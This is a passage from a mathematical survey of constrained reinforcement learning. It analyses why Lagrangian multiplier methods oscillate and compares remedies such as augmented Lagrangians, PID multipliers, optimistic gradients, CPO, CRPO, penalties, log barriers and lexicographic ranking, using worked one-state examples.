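$$\lambda_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{a_0} + \sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \lambda_0 = 1 - \sum_k \lambda_k.$$

A constraint can still receive almost all of the weight, but no weight can exceed 1. In the same test, the multiplier and the critic's error stayed bounded. However, while a constraint remains unsatisfied, the main task's weight $\lambda_0$ shrinks towards zero, and the agent has almost no incentive to improve on that task.

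## Changes to the Lagrangian method that make the final policy settle

The one-state example has $L = uv - \tfrac12$, and the plain update $(\eta v, -\eta u)$ is always at right angles to the line from the saddle point to the current point. To make the policy settle, a method has to add movement towards the saddle point. A quadratic penalty, optimistic gradients or a regulariser can do this. Another option is to let the multiplier keep changing after training and design the agent to work with a changing multiplier.

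### Damping with a quadratic penalty

The augmented Lagrangian method, which Hestenes and Powell introduced in 1969, subtracts a penalty on the squared margin. In the one-state example it gives

$$L_c = uv - \tfrac12 - \tfrac{c}{2}u^2, \qquad c > 0.$$

With very small steps, $u$ then changes at the rate $v - cu$ and $v$ at the rate $-u$. Half the squared distance from the saddle point therefore changes at the rate

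$$u(v - cu) - vu = -cu^2,$$

which is negative whenever the policy is off target. The rate is zero when $u = 0$, but if the multiplier is still wrong at that moment it moves the policy off target again, so the pair can't stall. It spirals inwards, or heads straight in if $c$ is large.

The penalty and its slope are both zero at $u = 0$, so the saddle point doesn't move. The penalty also breaks the tie behind the scalarization fallacy. At $\lambda = 1$ every policy had the same Lagrangian value, but $L_c = -\tfrac12 - \tfrac c2 u^2$ has a single maximum, at the correct policy. This is consistent with Szepesvári's argument because the square of an expected total isn't the expected total of any per-step reward, so maximising $L_c$ is no longer an ordinary MDP problem.

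Each gradient step is still an ordinary policy-gradient step, with $\lambda - cu$ as the weight on the constraint reward. If the policy misses the threshold by 0.1 and $c = 1$, it trains as though the multiplier were 0.1 higher. For an inequality constraint, the weight is $\max(0,\ \lambda - c(V_1 - \theta_1))$, so the constraint stops affecting the policy once the slack reaches $\lambda/c$.

This change adds another parameter to tune, $c$. With finite steps and simultaneous updates, $c$ must exceed the step size $\eta$. At $\eta = 0.1$ and $c = 1$, less than 1 percent of the initial distance remains after 100 steps. The fastest setting is $c = 2$. At $c = 10$, 36 percent of the distance remains, because the policy responds so strongly to the margin that the multiplier barely moves toward its correct value. Above about $c = 20$, the policy steps overshoot and the method diverges.

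### The same damping from a PID controller

Engineers use PID controllers to hold a temperature or a speed at a set value. The letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative: the controller responds to the current error, to the sum of past errors and to the change in the error. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, pointed out that the usual multiplier update is pure integral control, because it only adds up past violations. Let $e_k = \theta_1 - V_1^{\pi_k}$ be the violation at step $k$. Their rule is

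$$I_k = \max(0,\ I_{k-1} + e_k), \qquad \lambda_k = \max\big(0,\ K_P e_k + K_I I_k + K_D \max(0,\ e_k - e_{k-1})\big).$$

With $K_P = K_D = 0$, this is the plain update with step size $K_I$. The proportional term immediately raises the weight when the policy violates the constraint and lowers it when there is slack. In the one-state example, it adds $-K_P u$ to the multiplier, as the quadratic penalty did with $c = K_P$. The derivative term responds to a worsening violation before the violation has accumulated.

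Stooke and colleagues' rule and the quadratic penalty have identical equations of motion when both are written in terms of the weight that the policy trains with. Stooke and colleagues thought the two differed because the penalty added a curvature term to the equations. But they had written the two sets of equations in terms of different multipliers, and the extra term is absorbed when both use the training weight.

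Five years later, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, proved a discrete version of this equivalence. They leave out the derivative term and write the rule as a change from one step to the next:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k + \eta\, e_k + \omega\,(e_k - e_{k-1}).$$

For equality constraints, with $\omega = c$ and matching starting values, this rule and the augmented Lagrangian produce the same sequence of policies. This also holds for Adam and other first-order optimisers. For inequality constraints the sequences can differ, but near a solution both methods converge to the same points, provided every constraint that holds with equality has a positive multiplier.

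The equivalence gives the proportional-integral rule a convergence guarantee it had lacked. With suitable settings, the rule converges at a geometric rate from nearby starting points to any strict local optimum that meets standard regularity conditions. But neural-network policies usually don't have strict optima. In many networks, scaling one layer up and the next down leaves the output unchanged, so whole curves of parameters give the same policy. When the best policy is deterministic, a softmax network approaches it only as its parameters go to infinity. The theorem explains why the damping works, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular robot controller will settle.

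Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien show that the equivalence requires one policy step per multiplier update. With several steps, only the first follows the augmented Lagrangian, and the rest follow the ordinary one with the multiplier held fixed. PPO normally takes many gradient steps on each batch of data, so the theorem does not cover most deep reinforcement learning with PID multipliers. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend using the explicit augmented Lagrangian in such cases.

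### Tests of PID multipliers

Stooke and colleagues tested their rule on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots must reach goals without touching hazards. With the plain update, they saw oscillation or overshoot that settled slowly in most of the environments. Proportional control removed most of it, including on a difficult task with a walking robot that had 12 joints. They also totaled the constraint violations, without letting costs below the limit offset costs above it, and averaged four runs per setting. In the four environments where they systematically varied the integral rate $K_I$, adding proportional control reduced this total at all but the fastest rates.

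Raising $K_I$ alone also removed the oscillations, but it lowered returns because the multiplier reacted to every noisy cost estimate and swung the policy's objective between extremes. With proportional control, a moderate $K_I$ was enough to stop the oscillations, and the robot could keep learning its main task. On one walking-robot task, proportional control achieved combinations of high return and low violation that the plain update did not reach at any setting.

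Later comparisons are less favourable to PID control. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and ordinary multipliers "even after significant tuning efforts". In its car-navigation task, both had an average return of 2.91. The average cost was 13.72 with PID and 16.65 without, but the worst 1 percent of episodes had costs above 83 with PID and above 64 without. In the more recent comparison, Spoor and colleagues also found no consistent advantage for PID control.

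These results are consistent with the analysis of damping, which describes how quickly a controller approaches the saddle point for given gains. If a well-chosen plain update already keeps the oscillations smaller than the noise, damping can improve little. The evidence for PID control is strongest when the plain multiplier visibly oscillates and when nobody wants to tune $K_I$ for each task.

### Optimistic gradients

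Optimistic methods estimate where the gradient is heading. They replace the current gradient $g_k$ with $2g_k - g_{k-1}$, which adds the latest change in the gradient as a forecast of the next change. In the one-state example,

$$u_{k+1} = u_k + \eta(2v_k - v_{k-1}), \qquad v_{k+1} = v_k - \eta(2u_k - u_{k-1}).$$

The last step changed $v$ by about $-\eta u$ and $u$ by about $\eta v$, so the added terms, $\eta(v_k - v_{k-1})$ and $-\eta(u_k - u_{k-1})$, are roughly $-\eta^2 u$ and $-\eta^2 v$. Together they point straight at the saddle point. The plain step multiplies the distance to the saddle point by about $1 + \tfrac12\eta^2$, and the added terms subtract about $\eta^2$ from that factor, which leaves about $1 - \tfrac12\eta^2$.

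This method adds no penalty, so it introduces no bias and has no penalty strength to tune. But the inward pull is only of order $\eta^2$. Halving the distance takes about 137 steps at $\eta = 0.1$ and nearly 14,000 at $\eta = 0.01$.

Moskovitz and colleagues built ReLOAD on this idea. In its theoretical form, the updates to both the occupancy measure and the multipliers use the doubled gradient. The convergence theorem covers a class of problems that includes finite CMDPs. If the gradients change at most $M$ times as fast as the variables, and the step size $\eta$ stays above some positive number and below $1/(2M)$, then the last iterate converges to a saddle point. For CMDPs, they state the condition as $\eta < \tfrac12$, which assumes $M = 1$. Multiplying the constraint reward by ten would lower the upper limit on the step size to 0.05.

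The last policy then maximises the reward that the last multipliers define. ReLOAD reaches this policy, one of those tied for the maximum, by updating the policy and the multipliers together. An algorithm that fixes the multipliers from the start need not reach the same one, so it is still a fallacy to assume that the right fixed multipliers are enough.

The theorem on the speed of convergence assumes curvature that the plain CMDP Lagrangian lacks, so it gives no rate here. The guarantee also doesn't extend to neural networks, because the Lagrangian isn't concave in their parameters.

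The neural network version of ReLOAD trains the policy on $2q_k - q_{k-1}$, where $q_k$ is the current estimate of the combined value of each action. It keeps a copy of the previous value network and evaluates both networks on the same data, because a gradient saved from the last update would come from a different batch of states. A simpler version that reused the old gradient did almost as well in a two-state problem but much worse on the larger control tasks. ReLOAD also needs a limit on how far the policy can move in one update.

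One of the tests used Catch, a small game where a paddle catches falling balls. The constraint limited the time the paddle could spend on the left side. The plain method alternated between catching the balls but staying too long on the left, and obeying the limit but missing balls that fell there. ReLOAD learned to wait on the right until the last moment and then catch the ball, which kept it within the limit.

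Moskovitz and colleagues also built five control tasks with constraints that make ordinary agents oscillate. They had found that an existing benchmark avoided this problem because its thresholds were extreme. Over eight seeds, ReLOAD had the highest average score at the end of training on every task, ahead of plain multipliers, PID control and a fixed multiplier. With ReLOAD, the walking robot with the height limit learned to move forward on its knees, and a robot arm kept its tip in the target area while moving quickly. The plain agents controlling the arm either stopped or swung it in circles.

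The individual training curves and the behaviour of the final agents are better evidence that ReLOAD met its constraints than its lead in the average score, because the score penalises excessive caution but may not penalise violation at all. The score is the task reward minus the constraint overshoot, with the overshoot weighted by an estimate of the optimal multiplier. In the one-state example, with the exact multiplier of 1, the correct policy scores $-\tfrac12$, but so does $x = 0$, which ignores the constraint. They tie for the same reason that policies tie at $\lambda^*$. With a smaller weight, $x = 0$ would score higher than the correct policy.

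### When one optimistic side is enough

Moskovitz and colleagues prove that pairing an optimistic player with an ordinary one doesn't converge on the function $xy$. The convenient option of making only the multiplier optimistic and leaving the policy to a standard algorithm therefore isn't guaranteed to converge. They suggest that this may be related to the lack of a last-iterate guarantee for PID control.

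But Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that one-sided optimism converges on a class of problems that includes $xy$. Their result covers problems with a convex objective, linear equality constraints, a unique solution and no redundant constraints. For any $\omega > 0$, the method converges on these problems from every starting point if the steps are small enough.

The two results assume different updates. In the lemma's proof both players move at the same time, and the correction has the same coefficient as the ordinary step, so $\omega = \eta$. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien update the multiplier first, let the policy respond to the new value, and choose $\omega$ separately from the step size. Working out the long-run rates for the one-state example with $\eta = 0.1$ shows that either change is sufficient:

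| Method | Timing of the updates | Distance remaining after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | together | 164% |
| Quadratic penalty, $c = 1$ | together | 0.9% |
| Both sides optimistic | together | 60% |
| Only the multiplier optimistic, $\omega = 0.1$ | together | 100.5% |
| Only the multiplier optimistic, $\omega = 0.5$ | together | 12% |
| Only the multiplier optimistic, $\omega = 0.1$ | in turn | 61% |

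The lemma is correct, but its case, $\omega = \eta$, is on the boundary between moving inwards and moving outwards. With simultaneous small steps, the squared distance changes by a factor of about $1 - \eta(\omega - \eta)$ per step, so any $\omega$ above $\eta$ pulls the pair inwards. At $\omega = \eta$ the term $\eta(\omega - \eta)$ vanishes, and a much smaller term, of order $\eta^4$, pushes the pair outwards. If the updates alternate, the factor is exactly $1 - \eta\omega$ while the pair is still spiralling, so any small positive $\omega$ pulls it inwards.

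PID control uses separate coefficients, and Stooke and colleagues set $K_P$ well above $K_I$. The lemma therefore says little about the controllers people use.

### Regularising both sides

Ding and colleagues call the first of their two same-speed methods RPG-PD. Like the slow-multiplier method of Lu and colleagues, it adds an entropy bonus for the policy and a quadratic charge on the multiplier:

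$$L_\tau = L + \tau\left(H(\pi) + \tfrac12\lambda^2\right),$$

where $H$ is the policy's entropy, discounted over time. Because the multiplier minimises $L_\tau$, the added $\tfrac12\lambda^2$ discourages large values.

In the one-state example, let $z$ be the log-odds of $x$. The update is

$$z_{k+1} = (1-\eta\tau)\,z_k + \eta v_k, \qquad \lambda_{k+1} = (1-\eta\tau)\,\lambda_k - \eta u_k.$$

It shrinks both variables slightly before taking the plain step. The shrinking damps the rotation, but it also pulls the pair towards $z = 0$ and $\lambda = 0$, although the correct multiplier is 1. The pair therefore settles slightly off the solution, at $x = \tfrac12 - \tau\lambda$. With $\tau = 0.01$, the policy stops at $x \approx 0.49$. With $\tau = 0.08$, the value Ding and colleagues use in their experiment, it stops at about 0.42, which misses the threshold by 0.08.

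Reducing $\tau$ reduces the bias but also the damping. At $\eta = 0.1$ the pair still spirals outwards unless $\tau$ is above roughly 0.0125, so a more accurate answer also requires smaller steps. The general theorem has the same trade-off. To bring the reward loss and the violation below $\epsilon$, it sets $\tau$ in proportion to $\epsilon^2$ and the step size in proportion to $\epsilon^4$. The number of iterations is then on the order of $1/\epsilon^6$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes 64 times as many iterations.

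The assumptions are mild: Slater's condition and access to exact values. The process doesn't have to be able to start in every state, and the number of iterations depends on the size of the MDP only through the logarithm of the number of actions. A designer can remove the violation by setting the threshold slightly higher than necessary. If the threshold in the example were 0.51 and $\tau = 0.01$, the policy would settle at about 0.50. Ding and colleagues prove that a suitable margin works in general when $\epsilon$ is small enough.

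They extend the method to large state spaces, using a policy that depends on a limited number of features. Keeping the same rate requires statistical and approximation errors in the value estimates of order $\epsilon^8$, a much stricter condition than those for small MDPs. For a target error of 0.1, this is about $10^{-8}$, ignoring constants.

### An optimistic method with a fast rate

The second method, OPG-PD, is optimistic and has no regulariser. It keeps a main copy and a predicted copy of both the policy and the multiplier. At each iteration, it makes a new prediction by taking a step from the main copy, using the gradient at the last prediction. It then updates the main copy using the gradient at the new prediction. In the one-state example, the predictions follow the doubled-gradient rule exactly, as long as nothing hits the edge of its range.

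Its guarantee covers the policy itself, not only occupancy measures, so it applies to the non-concave problem that ReLOAD's theorem leaves out. The last policy and multiplier approach the set of saddle points at a geometric rate. According to Ding and colleagues, reaching an error of $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $\log^2(1/\epsilon)$ iterations. Cutting the error from 1 percent to 0.01 percent multiplies that figure by 4, while $1/\epsilon^6$ grows by a factor of $10^{12}$.

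The fast rate depends on stronger assumptions, namely that the process has a positive chance of starting in every state and that all optimal policies visit any given state with the same frequency. The rate also contains a constant that depends on the problem and may be extremely small. One limit on the step size is $(1-\gamma)^3/(4|A|)$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and four actions, this is about 0.00006.

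Ding and colleagues compared RPG-PD and OPG-PD with NPG-PD and PID control on a small problem, using a step size of 0.1 for all four. NPG-PD oscillated and ended in violation of the constraint. RPG-PD oscillated at first, then settled at a slightly lower reward than OPG-PD, as expected from its bias. OPG-PD hardly oscillated and had the highest reward. PID control was just as steady but, in their words, "highly sub-optimal", which shows that a method can have a flat curve and still produce a poor policy. The test doesn't show how a tuned controller would have performed, since every method used the same step size.

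### Language models with a KL penalty

Li and colleagues adapted optimism to constrained language-model training in February 2026. Their method also alternates predictions with real steps, but each policy update includes the KL penalty that keeps the policy near the reference model. If the method can compute the ideal response probabilities, the last policy and multipliers converge to the optimum at a geometric rate. This result also requires Slater's condition, bounded rewards, and a reference model that gives every permitted response at least some fixed probability. For a real network, the guarantee is only that the policy gets within some distance of the best one the network can represent, and that distance depends on the errors in the updates.

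They justify the method by claiming that ordinary primal-dual training may fail to converge here even though the saddle point is unique. The standard theory they cite doesn't guarantee convergence, because it needs curvature on both sides and the KL penalty supplies it only for the policy. But a missing guarantee doesn't prove failure, and their proof of failure uses a purely bilinear function, the same $uv$ example as before, which has no KL penalty.

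Putting the penalty back changes the answer. Suppose there are two possible responses and the best policy gives one of them with probability $x^*$. Near the optimum, the KL penalty contributes

$$-\frac{c}{2}u^2 \quad\text{with}\quad c = \frac{\beta}{x^*(1-x^*)},$$

which is the quadratic penalty of the augmented Lagrangian. Ordinary updates therefore spiral inwards when the steps are small enough.

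Their small example fits this analysis. It has one prompt and two responses, with $\beta = 0.05$ and an optimal probability of 0.3, so $c \approx 0.24$. With steps of 0.6 for both the policy and the multiplier, the plain method diverges and the optimistic one converges. By the same calculation, plain simultaneous updates would settle near the optimum with any multiplier step below 0.24. A step of 0.6 would also work if the multiplier update used the new policy instead of the old one, as in the general framework that Li and colleagues describe.

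So the claim is true for large steps and, at least near the optimum of this example, false for small ones. The claim matters most when the KL penalty is weak. With $\beta = 0.001$, simultaneous plain updates would need a multiplier step below 0.005, so an optimistic method that can use larger steps could save a lot of training.

Li and colleagues tested the same situation with a language model. They trained the reproduction of Alpaca that Huang and colleagues had used, with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF, and deliberately chose steps large enough to make the ordinary method unstable. The optimistic version ended with policies that satisfied the safety constraint and scored higher than the ordinary version's on both helpfulness and safety. This is evidence that the optimistic method tolerates badly chosen steps, but the experiment doesn't show whether optimism helps when the ordinary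 method is tuned. The scores also come from the same models that supplied the training signal.

The implementation also differs from the theory. Li and colleagues describe the policy update as standard PPO and apply the doubled gradient only to the logarithm of the multiplier. The method is therefore one-sided and closely related to proportional-integral control. The KL penalty adds damping, so there is no reason to expect the one-sided lemma to cause trouble.

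### Keeping the multiplier in motion

All these methods try to stop the cycle, but Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make it part of the agent, which keeps updating the multipliers during use. In their problem of monitoring two outer regions with $R_0$ between them, no weighted sum singles out an acceptable policy. With unequal weights on the outer regions, the agent gains nothing by visiting the less valuable one, and with equal weights it gains nothing by dividing its time between them.

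The method is called state augmentation because the multipliers become part of what the agent observes. During training, the algorithm samples many combinations of state and multipliers, holds the multipliers fixed, and trains a single policy $\pi(s,\lambda)$ to maximise $r_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i r_i$ for each combination. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can do this. When deployed, the agent follows the policy for $T_0$ steps between multiplier updates.

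In the monitoring problem, a multiplier below 1 makes an outer region worth less than the middle region, $R_0$. While both multipliers are below 1, the agent does best by going back and forth between $R_0$ and whichever outer region has the higher multiplier. Once a multiplier passes 1, the agent stays in that region until the multiplier drops again. With long blocks, the multipliers can stay bounded only if the agent goes back and forth in two thirds of the blocks and stays in one region in the remaining third. It therefore spends a third of its time in each region, which is optimal.

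The guarantee is the same as for dual descent, so it applies to long-run averages but not to individual blocks. If the multipliers start at zero and the step size is 0.1, they take about 120 blocks to reach 1. Until then, the agent spends only a quarter of its time in each outer region. Starting the multipliers near their optimal values would avoid most of that shortfall.

The procedure never produces a single memoryless policy for the original problem. When the agent is in $R_0$, its next move depends on which region it has neglected, and the multipliers record this. The rule is memoryless only if the multipliers count as part of the state. Freezing the multipliers brings back the problems of a fixed weighted sum.

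A good memoryless policy does exist, and in a problem this small one could find it from the record of the agent's actions. Over many long blocks, the agent leaves $R_0$ equally often in each direction, and from an outer region it stays as often as it returns. A policy that copies those frequencies chooses between two actions with equal probability at every step, which is optimal. With continuous states, one would have to train a second network to imitate the record. The augmented agent doesn't need this step, but it has to learn good behaviour for a range of multipliers and keep measuring its constraints for as long as it runs.

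## Constrained methods that do not search for a saddle point

In the one-state example, the policy cycles because the multiplier adds up past violations and takes time to fall. Several methods avoid this by not keeping a running multiplier. They instead solve the constrained problem directly, restrict each policy update, penalise violations in a way that slack cannot offset, or keep the objectives separate.

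### Linear programming

The two-state example has only three state-action pairs. Let $a$ be the share of time spent staying in the left state, $b$ the share spent going right from it, and $c$ the share spent in the right state. With a discount factor of 0 and a 3/4 chance of starting on the left, the linear program is

$$\max\; b + c \quad\text{subject to}\quad c - b \ge 0,\quad a + b = \tfrac34,\quad c = \tfrac14,\quad a,b,c \ge 0.$$

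The constraint limits $b$ to $\tfrac14$, so the solution is $b = \tfrac14$ and $a = \tfrac12$. Dividing each pair's share by its state's share gives the policy. The probability of staying on the left is $\tfrac12 / \tfrac34 = \tfrac23$, which is the constrained optimum.

With a nonzero discount factor, the flow equations link the two states. In the version with a discount factor of 1/4 and a 7/9 chance of starting on the left, they are

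$$a + b = \tfrac{7}{12} + \tfrac14 a, \qquad c = \tfrac16 + \tfrac14(b + c).$$

The largest $b$ that satisfies $c \ge b$ is $\tfrac13$, and then $a$ and $c$ are also $\tfrac13$. The policy stays with probability $\tfrac13 / \tfrac23 = \tfrac12$, which is again the correct answer.

The solver returns an exact optimum or reports that no policy is feasible. But the flow equations contain the transition probabilities and the starting distribution, so the designer has to know them. If the designer set the probability of starting on the left to 0.6 when the true value is 0.75, the solver would return a policy that stays with probability 1/3. In the real process, this policy has $V_1 = -0.25$, which violates the constraint.

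The program also needs a variable for every state-action pair. A robot arm with six joints, each recorded as one of 100 positions, has a trillion states before counting speeds.

The rewards must share a discount factor too. With different discount factors, a policy has a separate occupancy measure for each one, and requiring them all to come from the same policy isn't a linear constraint. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári cites Feinberg's theorem that checking feasibility is then NP-hard, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely to exist.

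Linear programming is a good way to check other methods on small problems. *Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Objective and Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2019) trained an algorithm with several target values for the objective to see which were achievable. After 80,000 iterations, the results placed the optimum between 9.55 and 9.625. A linear program that used the true dynamics gave an optimum of 9.62.

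### Steps that the algorithm predicts are safe

For larger problems, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proposed an algorithm (CPO) that restricts every policy update. It relies on the advantage $A_i^{\pi_k}(s,a)$, which is how much more of reward $i$ the current policy $\pi_k$ would earn by taking action $a$ in state $s$ than it earns from $s$ on average. The value of a new policy $\pi$ is the value of $\pi_k$ plus the new policy's average advantage, divided by $1-\gamma$. Computing that average exactly requires knowing how often $\pi$ visits each state, but the algorithm has data only from $\pi_k$. It therefore uses the old state frequencies and predicts

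$$\hat V_i(\pi) = V_i^{\pi_k} + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\;a\sim\pi}\big[A_i^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big].$$

As *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, such a prediction has the correct value and gradient at the current policy, so it is accurate for small changes. Each CPO update solves

$$\max_\pi\; \hat V_0(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat V_i(\pi) \ge \theta_i \;\text{ for all } i, \qquad \overline{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k) \le \delta,$$

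where $\overline{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence averaged over the states that $\pi_k$ visits. The last condition defines the trust region, the set of policies close enough to the current one for the predictions to be reliable.

The predictions are exact in the one-state example because there are no state frequencies to get wrong. Starting from $x = 0.9$ with $\delta = 0.01$, CPO lowers $x$ as far as the trust region allows and reaches one half on the seventh update. It stays there because a lower $x$ would break the constraint and a higher $x$ would reduce the objective.

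Solving CPO's local problem produces multipliers. *LOCU* (Lim and Yoo, 2026) therefore discusses CPO among primal-dual methods, while *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2025) calls it a primal method. CPO calculates the multipliers afresh at each update, so past violations don't accumulate in them.

Achiam and colleagues prove that if the update has a solution, the new policy satisfies

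$$V_i^{\pi_{k+1}} \ge \theta_i - \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_i}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is the largest average advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy has in any state. A similar bound limits how much of the objective a single update can lose. With $\delta = 0.01$, the possible violation is about $13\epsilon_i$ at $\gamma = 0.9$ but $1{,}400\epsilon_i$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no total can exceed 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$, so the bound guarantees nothing once $\epsilon_i$ is above about 0.07.

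Achiam and colleagues also derived a stricter update that never breaks a constraint or loses reward if training starts from a feasible policy. They didn't use it in practice because its steps become very small when the discount factor is close to 1.

CPO's update has no solution when the current policy is too far from feasible, so the algorithm needs a separate recovery step. In the example, the trust region around $x = 0.1$ reaches only to about 0.145, so it contains no policy that meets the threshold of one half.

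### Switching between the objective and the constraints

A simpler algorithm can start anywhere. Xu, Liang and Lan (2020), in *CRPO*, estimate all the values at each iteration and then take one ordinary policy step:

1. If every constraint holds to within a tolerance $\eta$, improve the objective and add the current policy to a list.
2. Otherwise, pick any violated constraint and improve that reward, ignoring the objective.
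3. At the end of training, return a policy drawn at random from the list.

CRPO starts correcting a violation immediately and stops once the constraint holds. A Lagrangian method can keep pushing the policy towards safety long after that, because the multiplier takes time to fall.

Suppose each step changes the log-odds of $x$ by 0.1 in the one-state example, with a tolerance of 0.01 and a start at $x = 0.9$. CRPO lowers $x$ for 23 steps and then alternates between 0.499 and 0.474, whereas plain Lagrangian updates ended up swinging between 0 and 1. Of these two values, only 0.499 is within the tolerance, so CRPO adds only that policy to the list. After 1,000 steps, the policy at 0.499 makes up about 96 percent of the list, and the rest are overly cautious policies from early in training.

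Xu and colleagues prove that the loss of reward and the constraint violation both shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ iterations (up to approximation error when the policy is a neural network), so halving them takes four times as many iterations. With function approximation, the comparable primal-dual bound on the violation was $1/T^{1/4}$, which requires 16 times as many. Like the average-iterate guarantees, this result applies to a policy drawn at random from training. But every policy on CRPO's list individually met the constraints, to within the tolerance and estimation error, which isn't guaranteed for each policy in a mixture of Lagrangian iterates.

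CPO therefore suits a physical robot that learns by acting, where it matters most to limit how far each update can violate the constraints, though CPO's limit is loose. CRPO is more useful in a simulator, where violations during training do no harm and the guarantee about the returned policy matters more. Lim and Yoo note that trust-region methods such as CPO have no guarantee of reaching a global optimum. They also argue that CRPO slows down with many constraints, because it handles one at a time and a step that fixes one can worsen another.

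### Penalties on the violation

A penalty can turn the constrained problem into a single maximisation, provided that it charges for violations without rewarding slack. In the one-state example, this means maximising

$$-x - c\,\max\!\left(0,\ \tfrac12 - x\right).$$

Below one half, the slope is $c - 1$, and above it the slope is $-1$. For any $c$ greater than 1, the function rises up to $x = \tfrac12$ and falls afterwards, so the constrained optimum is the only maximum. The Lagrangian with a multiplier of the same size agrees with this function up to one half and then keeps rising:

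| $x$ | Penalty on violation, $c = 2$ | Lagrangian, $\lambda = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.75 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 |

The linear term adds 2 to the objective for each unit of slack, although producing that unit lowers the return by only 1. The penalty adds nothing for slack.

The same argument works in any finite CMDP. A policy can beat the constrained optimum by at most $\lambda^*$ times the amount by which it misses the threshold. If $c$ is greater than $\lambda^*$, the penalty more than cancels this gain, so every infeasible policy scores below the optimum. Feasible policies incur no penalty, and the best of them is the constrained optimum. The designer therefore needs only an upper bound on $\lambda^*$. With several constraints, each needs its own sufficiently large penalty.

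Like the augmented Lagrangian's squared penalty, this one applies to the expected total. Applying it to each outcome separately would bring back the tie between policies. In the one-state example, an outcome has a constraint reward of either 1 or 0, so it falls short of the threshold by either 0 or one half. The average penalty is then $\tfrac12 c\,(1-x)$, and the objective becomes

$$-x - \tfrac12 c\,(1-x),$$

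which is linear in $x$. Its maximum is at 0 or 1, except at $c = 2$, where every policy ties.

Very large penalties also make training difficult. With $c = 100$ and gradient steps of size 0.01, a policy just below one half jumps to the limit at $x = 1$ and then takes about 50 steps to come back. With $c = 2$, the slopes on the two sides are $+1$ and $-1$, so the policy stays within 0.01 of the threshold. CRPO with plain gradient steps and no tolerance would make the same updates as this $c = 2$ case. A squared penalty removes the kink, but the policy then stops at $\tfrac12 - 1/c$, short of the threshold, which is why the augmented Lagrangian combines the squared penalty with a multiplier.

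### Log barriers

A barrier approaches the threshold from the safe side. It adds the logarithm of the margin to the objective, which in the one-state example gives

$$-x + \mu\log\!\left(x - \tfrac12\right), \qquad \mu > 0.$$

As $x$ falls towards one half, the logarithm goes to minus infinity. For $\mu$ up to one half, the maximum is at $x = \tfrac12 + \mu$, so $\mu = 0.1$ gives $x = 0.6$ and $\mu = 0.01$ gives $x = 0.51$. The policy is slightly more conservative than the optimum, and reducing $\mu$ in stages brings it closer.

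The policy that maximises the barrier objective also maximises the Lagrangian with multipliers $\lambda_i = \mu/(V_i - \theta_i)$. With $n$ constraints, the value of that Lagrangian is $V_0 + n\mu$, which is at least the constrained optimum. The policy's objective value $V_0$ is therefore at most $n\mu$ below the constrained optimum.

The logarithm of a negative number is undefined, so training has to start from a policy that satisfies every constraint with some margin. If nobody knows one, the algorithm must first find it, for instance by maximising the constraint reward alone. Even after a feasible start, too large a step can cross the boundary. Noise can also make the estimated margin negative, for example when the true margin is 0.01 and the estimate is off by 0.02. Xu and colleagues credit Liu and others with a 2019 barrier method for reinforcement learning, but write that no earlier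 method without multipliers had been proven to reach the best feasible policy.

### Ranking the objectives

Sometimes the designer wants a policy to be as safe as possible but doesn't know what threshold is achievable. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) ranks the rewards instead of setting a threshold. The agent maximises the first reward, then the second among the policies that are best for the first, and so on.

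Ranking the rewards is a different problem from a CMDP. In the one-state example, ranking $r_1$ first gives $x = 1$ and ranking $r_0$ first gives $x = 0$, so neither order gives $x = 1/2$. In any finite MDP with a fixed starting distribution, a large enough fixed weight on the top-ranked reward gives the same result as ranking, because there are only finitely many deterministic policies. In the example, any weight on $r_1$ above 1 is enough. But the required weight depends on the environment, so it is hard to choose in advance.

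The value-based version estimates each action's value separately for each reward. In every state, it keeps the actions within a tolerance $\tau$ of the best for the first reward, then narrows these down using the second reward, and so on. It converges to a policy that correctly prioritizes the rewards if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and $\tau$ is smaller than the smallest difference between two actions' values. That difference usually can't be known beforehand. For any $\tau$, the eventual loss on the first reward is at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$, which is 1 when $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\tau = 0.01$.

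The policy-based version does search for a saddle point internally. It improves each reward subject to keeping the higher-ranked ones near the levels already reached, and it learns multipliers for those constraints. The multipliers move more slowly than the policy, which is the order Szepesvári warned against. This order is less dangerous here because the threshold is close to the best achievable value. In the one-state example with $r_1$ ranked first, every multiplier above 1 gives the right policy, so overshooting does no harm.

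Skalse and colleagues compared both versions with three constrained methods in three simulated environments. In a grid where the agent had to reach a goal without entering unsafe squares, the value-based agent was the safest but earned no reward. The policy-based agents earned the most reward and were about as safe as two of the constrained methods, including the Lagrangian method RCPO. In a driving task at a busy junction, no algorithm had clearly fewer collisions than random behaviour, although several learned to reach the destination more often. The algorithms were solving slightly different problems, so these results don't establish which is the better constrained method. The lexicographic methods also don't guarantee safety during training.

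### Choosing among many trade-offs

A designer can also train policies for many preferences and then choose one that meets the constraints. This works only if the collection contains a suitable policy, but in the one-state example weighted sums reliably find only $x = 0$ and $x = 1$.

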